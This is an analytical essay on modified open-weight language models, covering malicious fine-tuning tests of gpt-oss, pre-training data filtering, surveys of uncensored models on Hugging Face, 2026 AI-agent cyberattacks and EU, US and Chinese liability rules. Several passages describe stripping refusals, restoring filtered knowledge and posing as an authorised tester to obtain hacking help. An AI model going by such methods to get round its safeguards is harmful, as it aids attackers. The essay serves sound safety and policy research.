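In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call their method malicious fine-tuning. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and trained the model on them with reinforcement learning, letting it browse the web. For computer security, they trained it as a coding agent on capture-the-flag challenges, which involve breaking into a practice system to find hidden text.

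They then found that the modified gpt-oss performed worse in these areas than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was itself below the company's "High" capability level. In biology, High means roughly that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. Compared with existing open-weight models, gpt-oss might have increased biological capabilities slightly, but it didn't increase them substantially.

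OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the 120-billion-parameter model didn't reach High even with OpenAI's own training methods. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored about as well. These findings contributed to the decision to publish the weights.

The study sets a useful standard because OpenAI had far more skill and computing power for fine-tuning than most attackers. But OpenAI tested its own product and decided for itself what counted as High. The study also covered only two subjects, so it provides little evidence about fraud or harassment, for which an attacker may not need an especially capable model.

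The result also covers only the methods of August 2025, but the weights will remain available indefinitely. Someone can now combine them with better training data, newer agent software or a more capable teacher model.

Small labs could not repeat this study for every fine-tune, and they wouldn't need to for a change in writing style. Repeating it would be more useful when a lab gives a strong model extensive further training on long programming tasks, because finding flaws to repair them takes many of the same skills as finding flaws to exploit them.

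### Filtering the pre-training data

A model can't easily reveal facts that were left out of its training data. EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested data filtering in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They removed text about biological threats from the training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. To find this text, they flagged suspicious documents with a list of terms and checked those documents with a small classifier. Filtering added less than 1% to the training computation.

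The filtered models did much worse on multiple-choice questions about knowledge relevant to biological threats, with no observed loss on unrelated tests. The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge with up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens of text on the subject. The filtered models were more than ten times as resistant to this as ordinary models with safeguards added after pre-training.

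A model trained to refuse dangerous requests still contains the dangerous knowledge, so an attacker only needs to remove the refusals. If the developer instead filtered that knowledge out of the training data, the attacker has to find the missing material and train the model on it.

That is harder but not impossible. At six FLOP per parameter per token, training a 6.9-billion-parameter model on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than a tenth of the computation for fine-tuning a 27-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens. An attacker could therefore train on much more text than the researchers did, if they could find enough that was suitable, though someone with that much specialist material may have less need for the model.

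A larger weakness is that the filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. Many people now run models as agents that search the web, and an agent might find what the filter removed. The models were also small by current standards, and multiple-choice questions only roughly measure whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Filtering works much better for specialised facts than for abilities like writing persuasive lies, which a model can learn from almost any text.

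A lab that only post-trains models can't use this method, because the base model's developer has already chosen the pre-training data. EleutherAI, which began with volunteers on Discord, could use it because it still pre-trains its own models. It helped produce some of the best evidence on protecting open-weight models, and it published the models so that others could try to break the protection.

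### How many models have lost their refusals

Garcia, May and colleagues (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, counted uncensored models for the security company 10a Labs. They searched Hugging Face for pages published between January 2024 and early March 2026 and used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 candidates. They found 3,471 original models whose developers had deliberately weakened or removed refusals, and 8,164 quantized or converted copies, about 2.4 copies per original.

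At least 1,055 accounts made the originals, and 61% of those accounts made only one. Three accounts published about half of the copies. One of the three has since disappeared from Hugging Face, along with the 936 copies it published. Garcia and colleagues argue that such models survive removal because other people hold copies. This is plausible, but they don't count how many of those 936 remain available elsewhere.

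Developers published about 89 originals a month until someone automated the process in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. Use did not necessarily rise as much. The number of applications built on these models had started growing months earlier, as programs for running models at home made them easier to install.

Other counts use different definitions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or about 1.7%. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 6,500 models carried tags advertising their lack of safeguards. Searching tags misses any model whose publisher doesn't advertise the change, including models that lost their refusals by accident.

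The label doesn't guarantee that a model will do whatever someone asks. In an earlier survey that Garcia and colleagues cite, modified models complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests. About 41% of the pages in the 10a Labs study were for models of three to eight billion parameters, which run easily on a laptop but are far less capable than frontier models.

Garcia and colleagues also found 1,643 software projects on GitHub that use these models. They classed 411 of them, or 25%, as openly malicious. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37%, and other projects summarised documents or wrote fiction. Of the 1,643 projects, 499 used Eric Hartford's Dolphin models, partly because they are easy to install. One GitHub user built two hacking tools on an older Dolphin model, including one for generating malware.

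These projects show what some people want to do, but not whether they have succeeded. All 1,643 had about 11,600 GitHub stars (similar to likes) in total, an average of only seven each. The researchers used a language model to classify the projects and didn't check its accuracy against human judgements.

### Evidence of misuse in 2026

The best-documented attacks of 2026 used models that nobody describes as modified. According to the security company CrowdStrike, an attacker broke into several South Korean financial institutions between late September and early October using ARTEX, a free program that directs AI agents through the steps of a cyberattack (*Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks*, The Korea Times, 2026).

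Bot Mutiny's *ARTEX AI and Claude Code Linked to South Korea Bank Hacks* (2026) quotes a news report on CrowdStrike's findings. The attacker mainly used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with some help from GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6. CrowdStrike thought the attacker had probably reached DeepSeek through a reseller. Vehent's *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (2026) treats the same attacks as a warning about models that criminals run on their own machines. That warning may be right in general, but if CrowdStrike is correct, this attacker depended on a service that somebody could have shut down.

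CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) describes a similar case, a spying operation that used DeepSeek and another commercial model. Vehent recalls another from 2025, in which Russian military hackers' malware sent requests to Alibaba's own version of a Qwen coding model, hosted through Hugging Face.

In November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in attacks of this kind since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as saying that attackers combine free hacking software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Martin's account of the NCSC's findings doesn't mention models modified by independent labs or hobbyists.

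The absence of known cases has a few possible explanations. Attackers may not need a modified model if they can get an ordinary one to help by claiming to be carrying out an authorised security test. They may also prefer a large hosted model to a small one that never refuses. Or they may be using modified models without leaving evidence, since a program running on a criminal's own computer is hard to investigate. The absence of known cases is therefore weak evidence that modified models are harmless, but it does count against claims that they are already driving the rise in attacks.

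Some of the clearest victims so far are people who downloaded modified models. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) describes five models advertised as uncensored whose files contained hidden malicious instructions or software. The five had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, though some may have come from automated systems. Two of them could give an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. The danger came from what the publishers added to the files, not from the missing refusals, but people looking for unrestricted models from anonymous accounts are easy targets.

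### The marginal-risk argument

Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do without it. If a model explains how to pick a lock, its marginal risk is close to zero, because books and videos explain the same thing. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk. In its framework, an evaluator should identify a specific threat and assess how serious it already is and how well existing defences work before estimating what the model adds. The paper found that most earlier studies of misuse hadn't completed all these steps.

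The argument supports most of the fine-tunes that small labs publish, because another model without refusals makes little difference if someone can already get an equally capable one. The attacks of 2026 partly fit this reasoning. According to Martin, the NCSC said that none of the weaknesses attackers exploited were new, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of what it had seen.

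But AI can make familiar attacks more damaging. The NCSC also found that AI agents made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent. If a criminal can try 1,000 companies for the former price of ten, many more firms with familiar weaknesses will suffer. An evaluation that tests only whether a model can do something a skilled person can't would miss this.

The choice of baseline also affects how much risk a release appears to add. OpenAI compared gpt-oss partly with open-weight models that were already public, and the next developer can include gpt-oss in its comparison. Suppose each of ten releases makes an attacker only 10% more effective than the one before. Every developer could truthfully call its contribution small, but the ten releases together would make the attacker about 2.6 times as effective. A fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any of these models existed, would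 show the total increase.

The baseline is also changing quickly. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, found that the AI of April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely available than 2025 models had, even to people without expertise. In an earlier study by their organisation, RAND, AI had given participants no statistically significant help. Conclusions drawn in 2025 about marginal risk may already be out of date.

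Another objection concerns comparisons with closed models. Commentary on Lawfare describes a test in which the open-weight Kimi 2.5 was competitive with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on structured security tasks, though weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. Kimi still gave attackers something new, even though the closed models had come out one or two months earlier, because the makers of closed models can monitor requests and ban accounts. Vehent notes that this control exists only while an attacker remains a customer. George Kurtz, the head of CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such attacks, made much the same complaint to an audience in Barcelona, according to Stokel-Walker.

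Provider controls are imperfect too, as the resellers in the Korean case show. The added risk from removing refusals therefore depends on how much those controls hinder a particular attacker. A well-funded spy agency can probably get round them or remove the refusals itself, but a model with its refusals already removed could substantially help a teenager with a grudge and no technical skill.

### What modifiable models make possible

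To study many of these problems, researchers need models they can change. Zhang and colleagues compared models' internal activations before and after training, which an outsider can't do with Claude or GPT. EleutherAI's filtered models are useful to other researchers because anyone can attack them and report the results. The finding that refusals are fragile helped persuade OpenAI to test gpt-oss without relying on them.

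Defenders also benefit, as Hugging Face's staff did when they used an open-weight model to investigate the break-in at their company. Security teams often need to read malware or test whether a flaw is real, and their requests to a model can look the same as an attacker's. About 16% of the projects in the 10a Labs study were cybersecurity tools, some of which probably have legitimate uses.

These benefits don't always require a public release, however. A researcher studying refusals can often modify a model privately or share it with other researchers on request, and a security company can often modify one for its own staff. A ready-to-use public copy helps them less than it helps people who couldn't have modified the model themselves.

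For small models that run on a laptop, the benefits of open modification seem to outweigh the extra risk at present. Many equivalents are already public, and investigators haven't tied the major attacks of 2026 to small models. The case for open modification is weaker when a model could give substantial help with a biological weapon. Companies can fix a software flaw within days of learning about it, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute. The company that publishes such a model's weights makes the most important decision before any independent lab considers the model, because anyone with enough skill can then remove its refusals.

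## Who is legally responsible for a modified model

If someone used Hermes 4 405B to commit fraud, a court or regulator could look at Meta, which trained the original model, Nous Research, which modified it, Hugging Face, which distributes it, and the person who committed the fraud. The European Union has the most detailed rule on when responsibility passes to the modifier. It depends mainly on how much computing the modification took, so a small lab can greatly change a model's behaviour without taking on any duties under the rule.

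### The European Union's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of task. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the current law, defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops a model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This includes providers outside the EU and those who give their models away.

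The Act doesn't say when someone who modifies an existing model becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission, the EU's executive, answered that in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). Someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced models. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of a significant change.

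Many developers don't publish that figure. If the modifier doesn't know it and can't estimate it, one of two fallback limits applies:

- 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, which is a third of the 10²⁵ at which the Act presumes such risk
- 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other model, which is a third of the 10²³ above which the Commission normally considers a text-generating model general-purpose

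The Commission chose a relative limit because training a larger model on the same data takes more computation. Its draft had a fixed limit of about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. All three sizes of Hermes 4 would have exceeded it, including the 14-billion-parameter version at 4.7 × 10²¹ FLOP.

### Applying the rule to real models

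The Commission accepts the usual estimate for training computation, C = 6 × parameters × tokens, and allows an error of 30%. Nous trained Hermes 4 405B on about 56 billion tokens:

6 × 405 billion × 56 billion = 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Nous therefore used 0.36% as much computing. Both models have the same number of parameters, so the comparison depends only on the number of tokens. To use a third as much computing as Meta, Nous would have had to train on 5.2 trillion tokens, 93 times as many as it did. That would cost about $27 million at the $4 per processor-hour assumed earlier.

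Training Llama 3.1 405B took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Commission would also count the computing used to generate unpublished training data, including rejected examples. Generating text takes about two FLOP per parameter per token. If a 405-billion-parameter teacher had written all 19 billion tokens of the Hermes dataset and Nous had rejected nine examples for every one it kept, this would add 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. The total would still be less than 1% of the computing Meta used to train the model.

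Arete-27B is even further below the limit. Nous's training on 52.8 million tokens took 8.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, about 0.03% of the lower fallback limit.

Some other small labs get much closer to the fallback limit, as the table shows.

| Model | Computing used (FLOP) | Limit (FLOP) | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes 4 405B | 1.4 × 10²³ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ (a third of Llama's training) | 1.1% |
| Arete-27B | 8.6 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10²² (fallback) | 0.03% |
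| INTELLECT-3, main fine-tuning stage only | 1.6 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²² (fallback) | 47% |
| Hermes 4.3 36B | about 2.5 × 10²² | 3.3 × 10²² (fallback) | 75% |

INTELLECT-3 may have exceeded the fallback limit once reinforcement learning is included. The Commission also accepts estimates based on processor time, and Prime Intellect's cluster had about 740,000 processor-hours available. If each processor ran at only 10% of its peak of 989 trillion operations per second, the total would be 2.6 × 10²³ FLOP, eight times the limit. Much of this wouldn't count because it includes experiments. It also isn't clear whether generating answers for reinforcement learning counts for a model without systemic risk.

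The fallback can be far stricter than the main rule. For example, if ByteDance trained the model behind Hermes 4.3 on 12 trillion tokens, a third of its computing would be 8.6 × 10²³ FLOP, and Hermes 4.3 would be at 3% of that limit instead of 75% of the fallback limit. An outsider can therefore become a provider more easily when the original developer keeps its training figures secret. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) also notes that the rule is difficult to apply when nobody outside the company knows the original figure.

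None of these numbers measures how much a model's behaviour changed. Arete and Hermes 4 405B answer sensitive requests very differently from the models they came from, yet both are far below the limit. Quantizing a model or averaging two fine-tunes can also change how a model responds, but neither involves any training.

The European Commission could argue that a modification below the compute threshold still makes the modifier a provider, because the threshold is only indicative. For example, removing all refusals from a very capable model might significantly change its systemic risk. But the Commission's *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers "specifically when" they exceed the one-third threshold, which suggests that it doesn't plan to use this argument often. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

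### What a provider has to do

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the modification. A provider of an open-source model is exempt from some duties unless the model has systemic risk.

| Duty | What a modifier must cover | Open-source exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | The changes and their testing | Yes |
| Information for companies that build on the model | The changes | Yes |
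| A representative in the EU, for providers based elsewhere | Appointment before release | Yes |
| A policy for complying with EU copyright law | The new training data | No |
| A public summary of the training content | The new training data | No |

For a model with systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission, test the model for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Protection against theft makes little sense for weights that anyone can download.

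"Open source" has a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model, although it can include reasonable safety restrictions. Apache 2.0 qualifies. Meta's Llama 3.1 licence doesn't seem to qualify, because it sets a limit based on a company's number of users, which the Commission rules out. Nous passes Meta's terms on with the larger Hermes 4 models, so it probably couldn't claim the exemption for them if it became their provider.

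The provider also can't charge for access to the model. A lab can sell optional services, such as hosting, as long as people can still download the weights for free. Collecting personal data counts as payment unless the provider needs the data purely for security. A lab that requires contact details before a download could therefore lose the exemption if it uses them for marketing.

Volunteers may be outside these rules. The Act covers models supplied "in the course of a commercial activity", even if they are free. A student who posts a fine-tune as a hobby probably isn't engaged in commercial activity, but a start-up that publishes free models to attract customers probably is. Many labs are in between, such as a lone developer who accepts donations.

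The Commission says a collective's coordinator is usually the provider, although the collective itself might be. This could be hard to apply to groups like the early Nous Research, whose members knew each other only by username. It could also discourage people from volunteering to coordinate a project.

A company can become a provider without training anything. If the original developer has clearly excluded the EU from its release, anyone who builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes the model's provider. This could apply to a small European business that builds an app on an American or Chinese model without checking the terms.

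### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for another year. It can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it is €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million, though the Commission promises a proportionate approach. Providers of models already on the market before August 2025, such as Llama 3.1, have until August 2027 to comply.

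The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Neither account mentions an independent lab. The evaluation unit had 36 people, according to Stan (2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it is unlikely to spend much time on hobbyists' fine-tunes.

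The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but an unofficial list of the amendments in *Digital Omnibus on AI* includes no change to the modifier rule or the open-source exemptions. The Commission doesn't seem to have revised its guidelines either.

Since 2 December 2026, one of the amendments to the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The ban depends on what a system produces, so a developer can't avoid it by using fewer FLOP in training. Because it applies to AI systems, it most clearly covers someone who offers a "nudification" app. It is less certain whether it also covers someone who only publishes an adapter that such an app could use.

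### California and New York

California's SB 53 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) took effect in January 2026 and covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. This total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. If a company pre-trained a model with 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and post-trained it with another 2 × 10²⁴, the combined total would exceed the threshold.

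The law is less clear when a second organisation does the post-training. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold as cumulative, which could make any fine-tune of a large enough model a "frontier model". But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, that much computing to train the model. A small lab that adds 10²³ FLOP to another company's model hasn't used 10²⁶ itself, so it probably isn't a frontier developer.

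Hermes 4 405B isn't covered on either reading. Even with all of Meta's training included, its training compute was 38% of the threshold. The figure for Trinity-Large, which Arcee pre-trained itself, was about 1.3%. A lab that started from a much larger model, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, would have more reason to check, but would first need to know how much compute Moonshot had used.

Even a small lab that qualified would have fairly light duties. It would have to publish a short report giving its website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. A model card can contain all of this. The lab would also have to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

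Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and their assessments of catastrophic risk. That figure includes affiliates' revenue, and Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act* suggests that major investors could count as affiliates. The law defines affiliates by control, so Nvidia's revenue would count towards Nous's only if Nvidia controlled Nous or the same person controlled both, and nothing suggests that either is the case.

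New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is now very similar to California's law. The law firm Davis Polk explains that it uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and also counts later fine-tuning. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

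The original version came somewhat closer to covering what independent labs do. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, it covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's answers if the computing costs exceeded $5 million. But it applied only to developers that had spent over $100 million on training frontier models. Nous's estimated training costs for Hermes 4 were far below both figures. No independent lab discussed here appears to have duties under either state's law.

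### The vetoed SB 1047

California had considered a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. Early versions placed duties on developers of "nonderivative" models (California Legislature, *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). That wording would have exempted anyone who modified an existing model, however extensively.

Legislators later added a threshold for fine-tuning. In the version that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee analysed, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ FLOP and cost over $100 million to train. Someone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have created a new covered model and taken on duties for it. A model fine-tuned with less computing would have remained a derivative, and the original developer would have had to take precautions against serious harm from it. Nous would have needed about 220 times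 the computing it used for Hermes 4 405B to reach the fine-tuning threshold.

Meta and other supporters of open models objected that no developer can control what strangers do with its weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. His main stated objection, which is more relevant to small labs, was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give people a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous.

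SB 53 didn't solve that problem. Like SB 1047, it covers only very large models, but it requires less of their developers. Legislators acknowledged in the text that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year.

### US federal policy and Chinese models

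Federal policy has generally favoured open-weight models. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American developers to release them, partly so that people abroad would build on American models. Steptoe reports that the plan also threatened action against states with burdensome AI laws. A presidential order in late 2025 aimed to limit state regulation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. If federal law overrode SB 53 and the RAISE Act, little would change for independent labs, because these laws hardly affect them.

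The government is much warier of Chinese models. The Action Plan called for testing whether they repeat Communist Party positions, and Nous Research writes that the government has restricted federal agencies' use of them, especially DeepSeek's models. These restrictions didn't stop Nous, a private company, from modifying the Chinese model Qwen and publishing the result in November 2026.

Federal agencies would still need to decide whether Arete counts as a Chinese model. A ban based on origin would cover it, because Alibaba did almost all the training. Arete might be allowed under a rule based on behaviour, but an agency would then have to test the security of its code as well as its political answers. Origin is easier to check, as long as publishers tag the parent model honestly.

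### China's rules for public services

China assigns responsibility mainly to whoever runs a service. Its 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI apply to organisations and individuals that offer generative AI services to the public in China, including those that use another company's model. The operator is legally responsible for the generated content as its producer. The measures don't apply to organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public there.

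If a start-up in Shanghai built a homework helper on a stranger's fine-tune of Qwen, the start-up would be legally responsible for the helper's answers to children, even if the stranger's changes caused the problem. This gives it a good reason to test the model first. The same rule also makes the start-up enforce the government's political censorship, so the rule's merits depend partly on what the government requires. The rule offers little protection against someone who downloads a model and uses it privately, because there is no public service to regulate.

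### Compute thresholds as a general solution

The strongest argument for a compute threshold is that developers can check whether they will exceed it before they start training. The formula uses only two numbers, and the result doesn't depend on a regulator's opinion of the model. A Commission spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* similarly called the test for general-purpose models fairly straightforward. A volunteer training an adapter at home can be confident of being below the limit without hiring a lawyer.

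The amount of computing used to modify a model is also a reasonable guide to how much new ability a developer could have added. INTELLECT-3 took vastly more computing than Arete and gained much more in mathematics and programming. But a regulator can infer almost nothing from the amount of computing about changes in values or refusals, because a small set of examples can be enough to remove a model's refusals.

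Lowering the limit wouldn't fix this. A limit low enough to cover Arete would also cover a lone developer who fine-tuned the same model on a billion tokens of recipes, which would take almost 20 times as much computing as Arete did. Legal duties would then apply to both a thoughtful change to a model's politics and a harmless cooking assistant, but still not to a merge that removed safeguards.

### Testing what changed

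Regulators could instead compare a model's behaviour before and after modification, and impose extra duties on the developer if the new version gave substantially more help with serious crimes. Even a hobbyist could afford a basic version of this test.

Choosing the test is much harder. Counting refusals doesn't distinguish a model that helps novelists from one that helps stalkers, and publishers could train a model to pass a known test. Most small labs also lack the experts to test whether a model would help with biological weapons. A government that tested political answers would gain dangerous influence over what models say.

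Behavioural tests seem better suited to disclosure than to deciding who is a provider. Rules could require anyone who modifies a model to name the parent model, describe the new training data and publish the results of a short standard test. California's transparency report is an example of how brief such a requirement can be. Disclosure would help honest users avoid accidental problems, but someone who wanted an unrestricted model could use the same information to find one.

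Even a one-page form would deter some people who publish casually. A law could limit the requirement to models with more than, say, 1,000 downloads, so that volunteers could experiment without paperwork. But download counts are a poor measure of use, and an account could stay under the threshold by dividing downloads among several copies of a model.

### Duties on the original developer

One large advantage of holding the original developer responsible is that the developer can act before the weights become public. Meta and Alibaba also have far more money and expertise than the people who modify their models. They can filter the pre-training data or run a worst-case test like the one OpenAI ran on gpt-oss, and a single test could inform decisions about thousands of derivatives.

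A developer can't predict every use of its weights. The Commission says the original provider can't reasonably foresee how large modifications will change systemic risk. Smaller changes are often easier to predict. Any company that publishes a capable open-weight model in 2026 should expect someone to remove its refusals, so it is fair to require the company to test for that.

Making the original developer pay for all harm from every derivative would go too far. Meta, for example, would be responsible for models it had never seen, and its safest response would be to stop publishing weights. Independent labs would lose the free base models that nearly all their work depends on. Developers in China might ignore a Western court's judgment and continue releasing models, leaving Western labs even more dependent on them.

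### Duties on hosting sites and cloud companies

Hugging Face is much easier to find than the anonymous developers who use it, so a law could require large hosting sites to verify publishers' identities, require a tag naming each model's parent, or test popular models. Testing might be cheaper than it sounds, because nearly all downloads from Hugging Face go to about 44,000 model pages. If a basic check of refusals cost $3 per page, checking them all would cost about $130,000. But many of those pages hold image or search models that need different tests, and the largest language models would cost more to run.

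EU law currently requires less of hosts. The Commission treats the person who uploads a model, not the repository, as its provider. The AI Act also leaves in place the EU's separate rules on hosts' liability, which generally protect a site that doesn't know about illegal material and removes it promptly once it does. This lets people publish without waiting for approval, so a lone developer can release a fine-tune the day after a new Qwen model appears.

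Stricter rules would probably make sites remove too much. A site that risks a fine for hosting a harmful model gains little from defending an unusual but legitimate one, such as a model that helps security teams read malware. Users can also share banned models elsewhere, as they did with GPT-4chan. Requiring accurate parent tags looks more promising because it would help people trace models without making Hugging Face judge each one.

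SB 1047 would also have placed duties on companies that operate large computing clusters. These companies can notice a customer who rents thousands of processors for months, but they have little chance of noticing a job as small as Arete. Networks like Psyche make detection even harder, because no single company may see the whole training run.

### Liability for the people who use a model

Someone who uses a model to commit fraud is already guilty of fraud. Punishing that person places no burden on volunteers and doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which models are dangerous. It also treats models like other general-purpose tools. But the offender may be anonymous, abroad or unable to pay, in which case the victim gets nothing. Punishment also comes too late for the most serious harms, such as the release of a pathogen.

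Many harms don't involve a criminal. A clinic might install a model that fine-tuning has made worse at medical questions and give a patient bad advice. The clinic chose the model and should have tested it, but the developer may have published scores that hid the problem. A fair court would consider what each knew and what each told the other, so an honest model card is also important here.

The EU's revised product liability directive, adopted in 2024, gives member states until 9 December 2026 to let people claim compensation for injuries and certain other losses caused by defective software. A business that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control can become liable as its manufacturer, and the directive sets no FLOP threshold for this. It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who gives a fine-tune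 away would usually not be liable. A company that built the same fine-tune into a product could have to compensate an injured customer, even if the hobbyist's training caused the fault.
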